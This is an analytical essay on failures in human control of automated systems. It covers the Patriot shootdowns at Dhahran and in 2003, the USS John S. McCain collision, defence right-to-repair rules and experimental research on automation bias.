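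The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack and ten days after its release. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Ding, in *Machine Failing*, writes instead that the Army gave the upgrade low priority because specialists discounted the possibility of long runs. The GAO's evidence shows that officials made this assumption, but not that it slowed the shipment. Installing new software also meant shutting a battery down for an hour or two, and the Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict. The quickest remedy would have been a message telling crews how many hours they could run the system before restarting it, though each restart would have left them without cover for about a minute and a half.

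### The McCain's last four minutes

A software error caused the failure at Dhahran, but the steering aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain worked throughout. The ship had received a new touch-screen steering and propulsion system in 2016. A sailor at the *helm* on the bridge normally steered and could also set the engine speed (thrust). A neighbouring station, the *lee helm*, could take over thrust, steering or both. An emergency station called *aft steering* could take over the rudder.

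The system had several modes. In computer-assisted manual mode, the most common one, steering orders went through a computer. In backup manual mode, they came from a wheel and travelled through analogue circuits. Moving steering from one station to another in computer-assisted mode required people at both to act, while in backup manual mode people at any station could take control without asking. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official investigation, gives the sequence of events on 21 August 2017.

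At 4.36 a.m., as the ship approached the Singapore Strait, the captain ordered the steering switched to backup manual mode. By about 5.19 the ship was travelling at 20 knots among merchant ships, and he saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the throttles. He ordered the lee helm to take over the throttles while the helmsman continued to steer. The crew had not discussed this change in its briefing for the transit.

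About 20 seconds before 5.21, during the transfer, steering moved to the lee helm as well. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to counter a current. His wheel now had no effect, and nobody at the lee helm knew they were controlling the rudder. The ship began to turn left, and at 5.21 the helmsman reported that he had lost steering.

The captain ordered the speed down to 10 knots and then to 5. Normally the two throttles were ganged, so moving one moved both, but the transfer had separated them without anyone noticing. The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds, according to the Navy's report as quoted by Paradies (2017), and the uneven thrust tightened the turn.

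At about 5.23 aft steering took control, lost it to the helm and took it again, all within 17 seconds. The second time, the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left. The Singapore investigators attribute this to a steering test, but Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* says the aft station was already set to that angle and the sailor there did not know. The crew then put the rudder to the right and had almost stopped the turn when the tanker Alnic MC struck the destroyer's left side at 5.23 and 58 seconds. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

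### Mode confusion

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) that the crew could have recovered control by pressing a single button on the bridge console, marked for emergency override to manual, and would then probably have avoided the collision. The boating magazine PassageMaker reprints the report's 27 findings.

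Pressing the button was the first step in the ship's own procedure for lost steering. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of the NTSB and Navy reports, explains why nobody did. The helmsman thought the button would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety and navigation, told him to skip the step because she believed the system was already in backup manual. It had been in that mode for most of the previous hour but no longer was. The Singapore report places steering wheels only at the helm and in aft steering, so a sailor at the lee helm could steer only by touch screen, in computer-assisted mode. That probably explains why transferring rudder control there also changed the mode.

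Her mistake was mode confusion in the strict sense, because she acted on a rule that was correct for a mode the ship had left about a minute earlier. The helmsman and the lee helmsman made related errors, as each had lost track of a setting that determined what his controls did. The helmsman did not know which station controlled the rudder, and the lee helmsman did not know that the throttles had separated.

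Such errors are likely when the same control does different things in different modes, when the system changes mode as a side effect of another command, and when the new state is hard to see. The McCain's crew faced all three conditions. An unresponsive wheel also feels the same whether the rudder machinery has failed or another station has taken control. The helmsman wrongly concluded that the machinery had failed, and the crew responded with an emergency procedure that moved control between stations several more times, which made it even harder to tell who was steering.

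The name "backup manual" added to the problem because it suggests a simpler arrangement with a person more firmly in charge. The captain told the NTSB that the mode gave a more direct connection between the console and the steering, and captains of other ships had told him that they preferred it too. The written guidance, however, named computer-assisted manual as the normal mode. By choosing the mode that seemed to depend less on the computer, these captains gave up the safeguard that required two people to agree to a transfer.

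### What the manual, the course and the screen left out

The crew could not have learned the missing facts from the ship's documents. According to Soule's summary of the NTSB's findings, the Navy's operating instructions had no steps for moving engine control between bridge stations, no procedure for ganging the throttles, and no warning about actions that would separate them. The ship's own written procedures had no guidance on shifting steering from one bridge station to another. These are ordinary tasks, and a manual writer who already knew how the system worked might not have thought they needed explaining.

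The screen had an indicator to show when the throttles were ganged, but the technical manual did not explain what it meant. The bridge also had many displays of propeller speed, and NTSB investigators who visited a similar ship could read them from almost anywhere on the bridge. The throttles still stayed mismatched for over a minute. Nobody was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders, so the crew had little reason to look at the displays.

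Training was also inadequate. The list of tasks that sailors aboard the McCain had to complete to qualify for these stations did not include transferring control. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate who supervised the watch were on loan from the Antietam, a warship without this system. On the day the boatswain's mate arrived, the captain signed his qualification. The officer responsible for training on the bridge equipment did not understand the transfer procedure either. Either the contractor's staff never taught it, or the knowledge was lost as it passed from one group of sailors to the next.

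The alarms on the other ship, a tanker, did not warn its crew in time. The tanker's radar could warn of a ship on a collision course only after its officers had selected that ship as a target. They had set the alarm for any selected ship that would pass within three nautical miles in the next 12 minutes. In a lane where ships were overtaking one another at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 miles, almost every ship they selected would have set it off. The master tried to select the destroyer but could not. Warnings appeared less than two minutes before the impact, and the bridge team could not later recall whether it had noted them. The NTSB concluded that the master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid the collision.

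The destroyer may have had the opposite problem. Longreads describes its bridge system as fraught with "false alarms" and prone to cascading failures. If so, a crew used to real faults would readily believe a report that the steering had failed. The Singapore investigators found that nobody on the bridge checked whether it had.

### Design, fatigue and command

Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) points out that the Navy's 2017 public report concentrated on the crew's errors, while the NTSB treated them as contributing factors. The NTSB's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen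 controls made the operators' errors more likely, but its statement of probable cause does not mention the screens.

There is strong evidence that command decisions contributed to the accident. The captain changed who controlled what while other ships were close by, and no senior officer questioned the order. Members of the bridge team had suggested bringing the more experienced team for narrow waters on watch earlier, but he scheduled it for 6 a.m. That team would have included a master helmsman and a qualified engineer at the lee helm. Bringing it on watch earlier might have prevented the accident, even with the same screens and manual.

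Fatigue also mattered. The 14 people on the bridge watch had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24 hours, and the NTSB judged the lee helmsman acutely fatigued. A rested crew might have seen that the propellers were turning at different speeds. However, the helmsman did not know what the override button did and the officer of the deck did not know that the mode had changed, and more rest would not have corrected either problem.

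Some evidence suggests that the design was not solely to blame. According to gCaptain, the bridge system had operated for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to make do with it. But such workarounds can hide a hazard from the people who could remove it. Other captains also preferred backup manual, which suggests that the McCain's captain was not unusually careless. The Navy and its contractor had failed to make clear across the fleet what crews lost by using that mode.

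Lack of knowledge therefore best explains how the emergency began, while fatigue and command decisions help explain why the crew did not recover. Designers as well as trainers contributed to that lack of knowledge. In Ding's theory, the unexplained transfer would be a flaw that earlier trials with ordinary crews might have exposed. He quotes a complaint in the Navy's own review that designers tend to add automation without considering operators proficient with older equipment. The sailors on loan from the Antietam were such operators.

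The Navy later decided to change the equipment as well as the training. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy planned to install physical throttles on all destroyers of this class that had the touch-screen system, starting in the summer of 2020. A mismatch between two levers is easier to see and feel than one between two numbers on a screen, and it needs less explanation. The wider reforms are harder to judge. After the McCain collision and another that summer, which together killed 17 sailors, a Navy review recommended 112 corrective actions. The Navy marked them all complete within two to three years, but CIMSEC's *We Are At Risk of Forgetting the Lessons of the 2017 Collisions* (2025) cites a series of serious mishaps in the preceding year as reason to doubt that they lasted.

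### Contractors' rights over technical data

Even a complete manual helps only the people who are allowed to read it. Contractors often hold rights over a system's technical data, which includes the drawings, specifications and repair instructions that describe how it works, and they can also hold rights over its software. *Military Right to Repair Reform Could Reshape Readiness and Innovation* (2025) describes service members who know how to fix a broken part but have to wait for a contractor or ship the whole system home because they cannot get the manuals, tools and digital parts files.

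Restrictions on who may repair a system also affect what its operators know about it. A mechanic who takes a system apart learns how its parts depend on one another and which ones fail. When the manufacturer's technician does the work, the technician gains that knowledge instead, and the unit may learn only that the system is running again.

Under American law, the government's rights in the technical data it obtains depend partly on who paid for the development. If a contractor paid for all of it, the government receives only "limited rights", though it may still show the data to outsiders for emergency repair and overhaul, according to ITIF's *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn't Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025). Reformers want the government to start from broader *government-purpose rights*. These let it share the data with other companies for government work, including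 competing contracts, but not for ordinary commercial use.

*Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) explains that contractors fear they would lose revenue and control over their intellectual property. The concern is reasonable, because a company may hesitate to invest its own money in a design if the government can give the drawings to a rival. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also notes that Congress has already given the Pentagon two ways to bring contractors' skilled workers into military depots. But those workers bring their knowledge only to the depot, and a crew at sea needs it on board.

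Opponents also dispute how much the restrictions matter. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* cites a GAO study in which missing parts were the main reason Army ground combat vehicles were not ready, and attributes 70 per cent of the Bradley fighting vehicle's shortfall to them. This is a good reason not to expect too much from reform, but a weaker reason to keep the present rules, because a military with access to digital parts files could make some of the missing parts itself or order them from another supplier.

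Data rights were not the main problem at Dhahran or aboard the McCain. The Army's own project office knew about the fault in Patriot's clock and could rewrite the software, but its warning failed because it did not say how many hours of continuous running were too many. The documents aboard the McCain lacked instructions that the crew needed. Wider rights would let the government show a system's documentation to independent specialists, who might notice such gaps, but would not oblige a contractor to write an instruction that nobody ordered.

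In 2025 both chambers of Congress passed versions of a military right to repair with White House support, but the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, omitted the mandate (Fox News, *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill*). President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025 (Greenberg Traurig, *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*).

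The proposal returned in 2026 in a broader form. In June the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment that would make government-purpose rights the default for technical data, software and software documentation delivered under future contracts. A contractor could keep tighter control only by showing that it needed to, according to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026). Defense Daily reports that the Senate committee's version sets a similar default for noncommercial products. *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) describes a disagreement between defence companies, which warn that these provisions would weaken their intellectual property, and some scholars, who think the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets. In late 2026 the two chambers were still negotiating the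 final text, and the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, doubted that major reforms would survive (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*).

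## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Besides the drifting clock, Patriot had another fault that developers knew about and crews did not. A series of operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified the objects it was tracking, but Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that crew training never covered this. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases the operators believed the aircraft was an incoming missile.

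### How a Patriot crew comes to fire

When a Patriot battery's radar detects an object, the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The control station displays the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends the object a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. This technique is called identification friend or foe (IFF). If the transponder has failed, the system receives no reply, just as it would from an enemy missile.

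The crew also considers information from other sources, such as the routes of friendly aircraft, and checks whether the rules of engagement allow it to fire. Operators can still abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ only in whether a launch needs the crew's approval. If a crew has not decided whether to fire because it is slow, distracted or unsure, the system does not launch in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode.

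### A mode designed for nuclear war

In Safeguard, the source of Patriot's automatic mode, the computer controlled the engagement once operators had authorized it. This was reasonable where there were few friendly objects to hit and a missed warhead could destroy a city. A mistaken Patriot launch can kill an allied crew, but the Army adopted Safeguard's logic without fully accounting for this difference.

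Hawley worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies suggested that it was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, by which Hawley meant that it handled ambiguous cases poorly. The Army's first instructions against using the mode were consistent with this.

Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. Using automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 was a defensible exception, since a falling ballistic missile resembles Safeguard's targets more than an aircraft does. But the overconfidence that followed became part of Patriot's culture. By 2003, according to Hawley, that culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews believed that the system would not confuse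 aircraft with missiles.

Hawley accepts automatic mode in some situations. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insists on closely controlling each engagement may be overwhelmed. But he objects to a mode that is almost all or nothing.

### What automatic mode leaves to the crew

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind the ten-step scale of automation, distinguished between sharing control, where people and computers handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trading it, where one takes over from the other. Hawley and colleagues classify a Patriot operator's switch to automatic mode as a trade. The operator then has to judge when to take control back, for example when friendly aircraft enter an area where the crew expected only missiles.

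That is hard to judge when the computer does most of the work. The research that Hawley and colleagues cite suggests that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to produce vigilance at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

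Hawley and colleagues add that the tasks automation leaves to operators may be too unrelated to help them build a good mental model. An operator who does not know what the computer's classifications depend on has little basis for questioning them.

Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even though someone at the console has the power to intervene. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. In his experience, officials think little more than "a warm body" at the control station satisfies the requirement.

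### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the first shootdown. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no response. The crew fired in self-defence, and both men in the Tornado died.

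The criteria programmed into the Patriot's computer for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide. They were therefore very broad, and a descending Tornado without a working transponder met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

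The battery was poorly equipped to discover the mistake. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. It could send encrypted IFF queries, known as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using. The board thought the weak link to headquarters might have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain.

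The Tornado's crew also did not know that the aircraft's IFF had probably failed. There was no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission, and the most likely reason was a power failure. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and they were correctly set. The crew could follow the procedures for a failed IFF only if it knew about the failure.

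### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, Patriot units began putting their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement, but the workaround made a routine order to ready the launchers the last step before a launch.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala on their way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Hawley, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because the computer already had a target, it fired an interceptor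 as soon as a launcher became available. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and instead locked on to the jet flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have left the launchers waiting for authorisation. The director made the same kind of error as the crew on the bridge of the McCain, where a control also had different effects in different modes. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

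Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in a summary that The Washington Post reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself was among the targets. The matching reports made operators at all three sites more confident in the identification, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

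The accounts differ on whether the operators were tracking the jet or nothing at all, and on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's own versions also differ. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's account. CBS-11 News (2004) also reported evidence that friendly aircraft appeared incorrectly on Patriot radars.

Unlike the official summary, Hawley's later version explains how a jet was mistaken for something much faster. The two accounts may be compatible on the order to fire, because a summary could record the "ready" order as a launch order if it led to a launch. In either case, the operators probably gave the second battery's report too much weight. If the same interference or software flaw affected both batteries, their agreement was not independent confirmation.

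An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial rewrite of a news story, adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but gives no details. If that is correct, it counts against Hawley's view that the crews acted as the Army had trained them to.

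The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for getting permission to be practical, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, there were no more missiles to intercept.

### The F-16 and the two counts

In another incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after taking it for an enemy missile site, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and the pilot attacked a radar in response. Like the Patriot crews, the pilot acted in self-defence because of a false identification.

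The F-16 incident probably explains why accounts of the war give two different error counts. The lower count, two in 11, covers engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The higher count, three in 12, appears to add the F-16 incident. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so it belongs in a count of friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot but not in a count of Patriot engagements. The correct share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft is therefore two in 11, or 18 per cent.

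Neither figure measures how often Patriot misidentified the friendly aircraft it observed. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot fire units, and the task force estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even very rare misidentifications could account for a large share of the launches.

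### What the inquiries found

The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended; eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The task force also identified three shortfalls that contributed to the friendly-fire incidents.

One shortfall was the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war. The task force members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Another was that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft did not share and combine their data in the way military planners tended to assume they did, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's way of operating, which was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks. The Army had trained crews to trust the software.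 The task force recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

The British board listed contributory factors without ranking them. Besides the classification criteria and IFF problems, they included the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training, and a published return route that took no account of where Patriot batteries were. Central Command's own Tornado investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, but the British board considered the rules themselves part of the problem.

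At Vane's request, Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory investigated how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were likely. They started with what they called *undisciplined automation*, which Parasuraman and Riley call *abuse*. Developers knew that the software misclassified tracks and assumed that crews would compensate, but no test ever confirmed that they would. The crews assumed that the software did not make such mistakes, so they could not compensate for them.

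The laboratory also found that the Army often placed inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had atrophied.

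Hawley gives an administrative reason why test results had so little effect on training. The programme manager has to submit a plan for correcting any equipment fault that an operational test reveals. Testers can report training faults to the commands responsible, but those commands do not have to reply. He also criticises his own profession. Human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for about 20 years without raising the alarm in their reports, and colleagues dismissed many crew problems as training issues to fix later, most of which were never fixed.

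He had warned of the problem in a 1992 working paper, but it is difficult to judge how specific the warning was because the version published in 2005 includes later research and refers to the 2003 war. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict what kinds of errors will occur, not when or how often. Such a prediction was enough to justify caution about automatic mode, but a commander could not have used it to decide which track to doubt.

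### Weighing the explanations

Poor identification is the strongest explanation for the loss of the Tornado. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Poor identification explains the loss of the F/A-18 less well, at least in Hawley's later account, in which the track did not correspond to any aircraft and so a transponder could not have corrected it.

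It is harder to show that the crews relied too heavily on the system than Hawley's diagnosis of automation bias suggests. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence against the system's classification. The symbol, the flight path and the lack of a transponder response all indicated a missile. The crew did not understand how easily a friendly aircraft could produce the same signs. Its trust in the system was misplaced, but the Army had taught the crew to trust it.

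The evidence against rote training is stronger because it comes from the Army's board and the British inquiry as well as from Hawley, who had spent years calling for better preparation of crews. But crews with the same training intercepted nine ballistic missiles, and telling them only to trust the system less could have led to deaths on the ground. They needed to know which classifications to doubt, and their training had not covered false alarms or the particular threats in Iraq.

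Even that knowledge might not have saved the Tornado. The British board says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than 10 seconds. If Hawley is right, the crew hardly had time to apply any knowledge. With a minute, a well-informed crew could have waited to see whether the track changed course, but they would have been risking their lives on a guess that the object was not a missile. The people who set the criteria, planned the return route and deployed the battery without its radios had far more time to prevent the accident.

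The British account also describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that an operator approved the shot. If so, semi-automatic mode would not have been enough to prevent the accident, because an operator with no reason to doubt the symbol would probably approve the launch.

A gap in the operator's knowledge explains the F/A-18 shootdown better, if Hawley's later account is accurate. The tactical director needed to know, and remember, that "ready" meant "fire" while the batteries were in automatic mode. A short briefing could have told him that, and he did not need to understand the radar or the software. If he deliberately ordered a launch, as Central Command's summary implies, knowing the mode would not have helped, and the false track and the apparent confirmation from a second battery would be the better explanation.

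### What the Army changed

The Army replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so an order to prepare launchers no longer doubles as an order to fire. The Army also increased oversight of engagement decisions and added incidents like those of 2003 to training. Instructors now teach crews to query the system about how it has classified a track. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right.

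In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the problems found in the war, along with a new command post designed to give decision-makers a fuller picture. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance, reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training without reaching the required level of performance, so it was hard to tell how much of the problem came from the software. His team nevertheless came under heavy pressure to support the system's release on the promise that its problems would be fixed later.

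The Army Evaluation Center similarly found that the 2006 software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. In remarks that Armed Forces Journal published in 2011, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said a later test had shown the same problem, which he attributed to Patriot's growing complexity. Improvements to the software could therefore widen the gap between what operators needed to know and what they knew.

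By 2017, Hawley saw only partial progress. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and most of its changes were additions to older courses. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they had not trained for. The Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot launch.

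## What experiments show about automation bias

Since the shootdowns of 2003, Army instructors have taught Patriot crews to question how the system classifies a track. This training is based on the assumption that crews relied on the system too much because they knew too little about its faults. Christianson and colleagues make the same assumption when they recommend teaching operators what an AI system can and cannot do, arguing that people judge risks more accurately once they learn how likely those risks are. Accidents are a poor test of this assumption because investigators can rarely establish what a crew would have done with better information. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers control when the machine is wrong and what they tell people about it.

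### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

The founding experiment on automation bias used students instead of pilots. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the aid. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

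Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events, spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. For half the students, an automated aid on the same screen announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

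The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of these events on average, while students working without it missed 3 per cent. In six other cases, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 65 per cent of these instructions on average. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

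All 40 of these students remembered that the gauges were accurate, and 37 remembered that the aid was not always right. On average they estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still depended on it when it was wrong.

One result seems to support the idea that knowledge protects people. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often also followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). However, the cause may run the other way, because students who obeyed the aid without checking the gauges would not have discovered that it was wrong. Skitka's summary of this result states the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table of correlations does not support this. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map also made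 more errors.

The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this was true only on the events where the aid failed. Across all 100 events in Skitka's report, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average and students without it to 83.68. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Relying on the aid was therefore better if every event counted equally, but worse if a mistake on one of those 12 mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary event. In air defence the difference is usually much greater, because a rare mistake can kill an allied crew.

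The task was also simpler than most that soldiers share with a machine. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings writes that full automation is often the best solution for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail, and contrasts these with decisions in dynamic environments. Pressing a button when a gauge turns red is a rigid task that a designer could automate by wiring the gauge to the button. Identifying an unknown aircraft near a war zone involves decisions in a dynamic environment, so the rates from the simulator are a weak guide to how often a military crew would make the same errors.

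### A second person at the controls

Military crew members seldom work alone, so a second person might catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs made as many errors as the students who worked alone. On average, crews of either size missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference either, but a warning about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors.

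One possible reason Skitka mentions is that people often put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it. The multiplication problems may also have distracted the second student from the instruments. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but both could apply to a real control room, where every crew member has other work.

### Attention and experience

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, argues that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Earlier writers had usually treated them as separate problems. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight simulator, the joystick needed constant correction while the gauges hardly ever did, so the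 gauges were the obvious thing to neglect.

Skitka distinguishes two ways of following a wrong instruction from a machine. People may act without checking any other source of information, or they may see conflicting information but give it less weight than the machine's advice. Learning how often the machine fails may correct the second error. But even someone who knows all about the machine may still fail to check other sources, because they have to remember to do so at the right moment and in the middle of other work.

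*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016. He had become so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while dealing with emails and calls, and he added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". He was better placed than almost any customer to know what the system required of its driver. One anecdote proves little, but his behaviour matches that of Skitka's students.

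Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong recommendations from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the aid. But Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Expertise in the task therefore has no consistent effect. It may help people recognise bad advice, but it does not ensure that they examine the advice they are given.

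Experience with a particular machine can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who work with a good machine learn, correctly, that it is nearly always right, but they cannot infer from this when to expect errors.

People may also carry trust over from one machine to another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system transferred their trust in it to other systems. A soldier who moves from a reliable system to a less reliable one could do the same, particularly if the displays look alike.

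### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

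Participants first learned which features to look for and practised on five pictures of aircraft, with feedback after each. They then judged ten more under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most of these judgements, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" for the task or as still going through it.

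Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' knowledge of AI with an index that combined how much they had heard or read about it, whether they had used it or written computer programs, and how they did on two quiz questions. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more, and further study could then make them rely on it less.

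These percentages count every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. Horowitz and Kahn also report that, among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were corrections, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This is better evidence that knowledge helps than the curve is, because it shows that people with more AI background were more selective about which advice they took.

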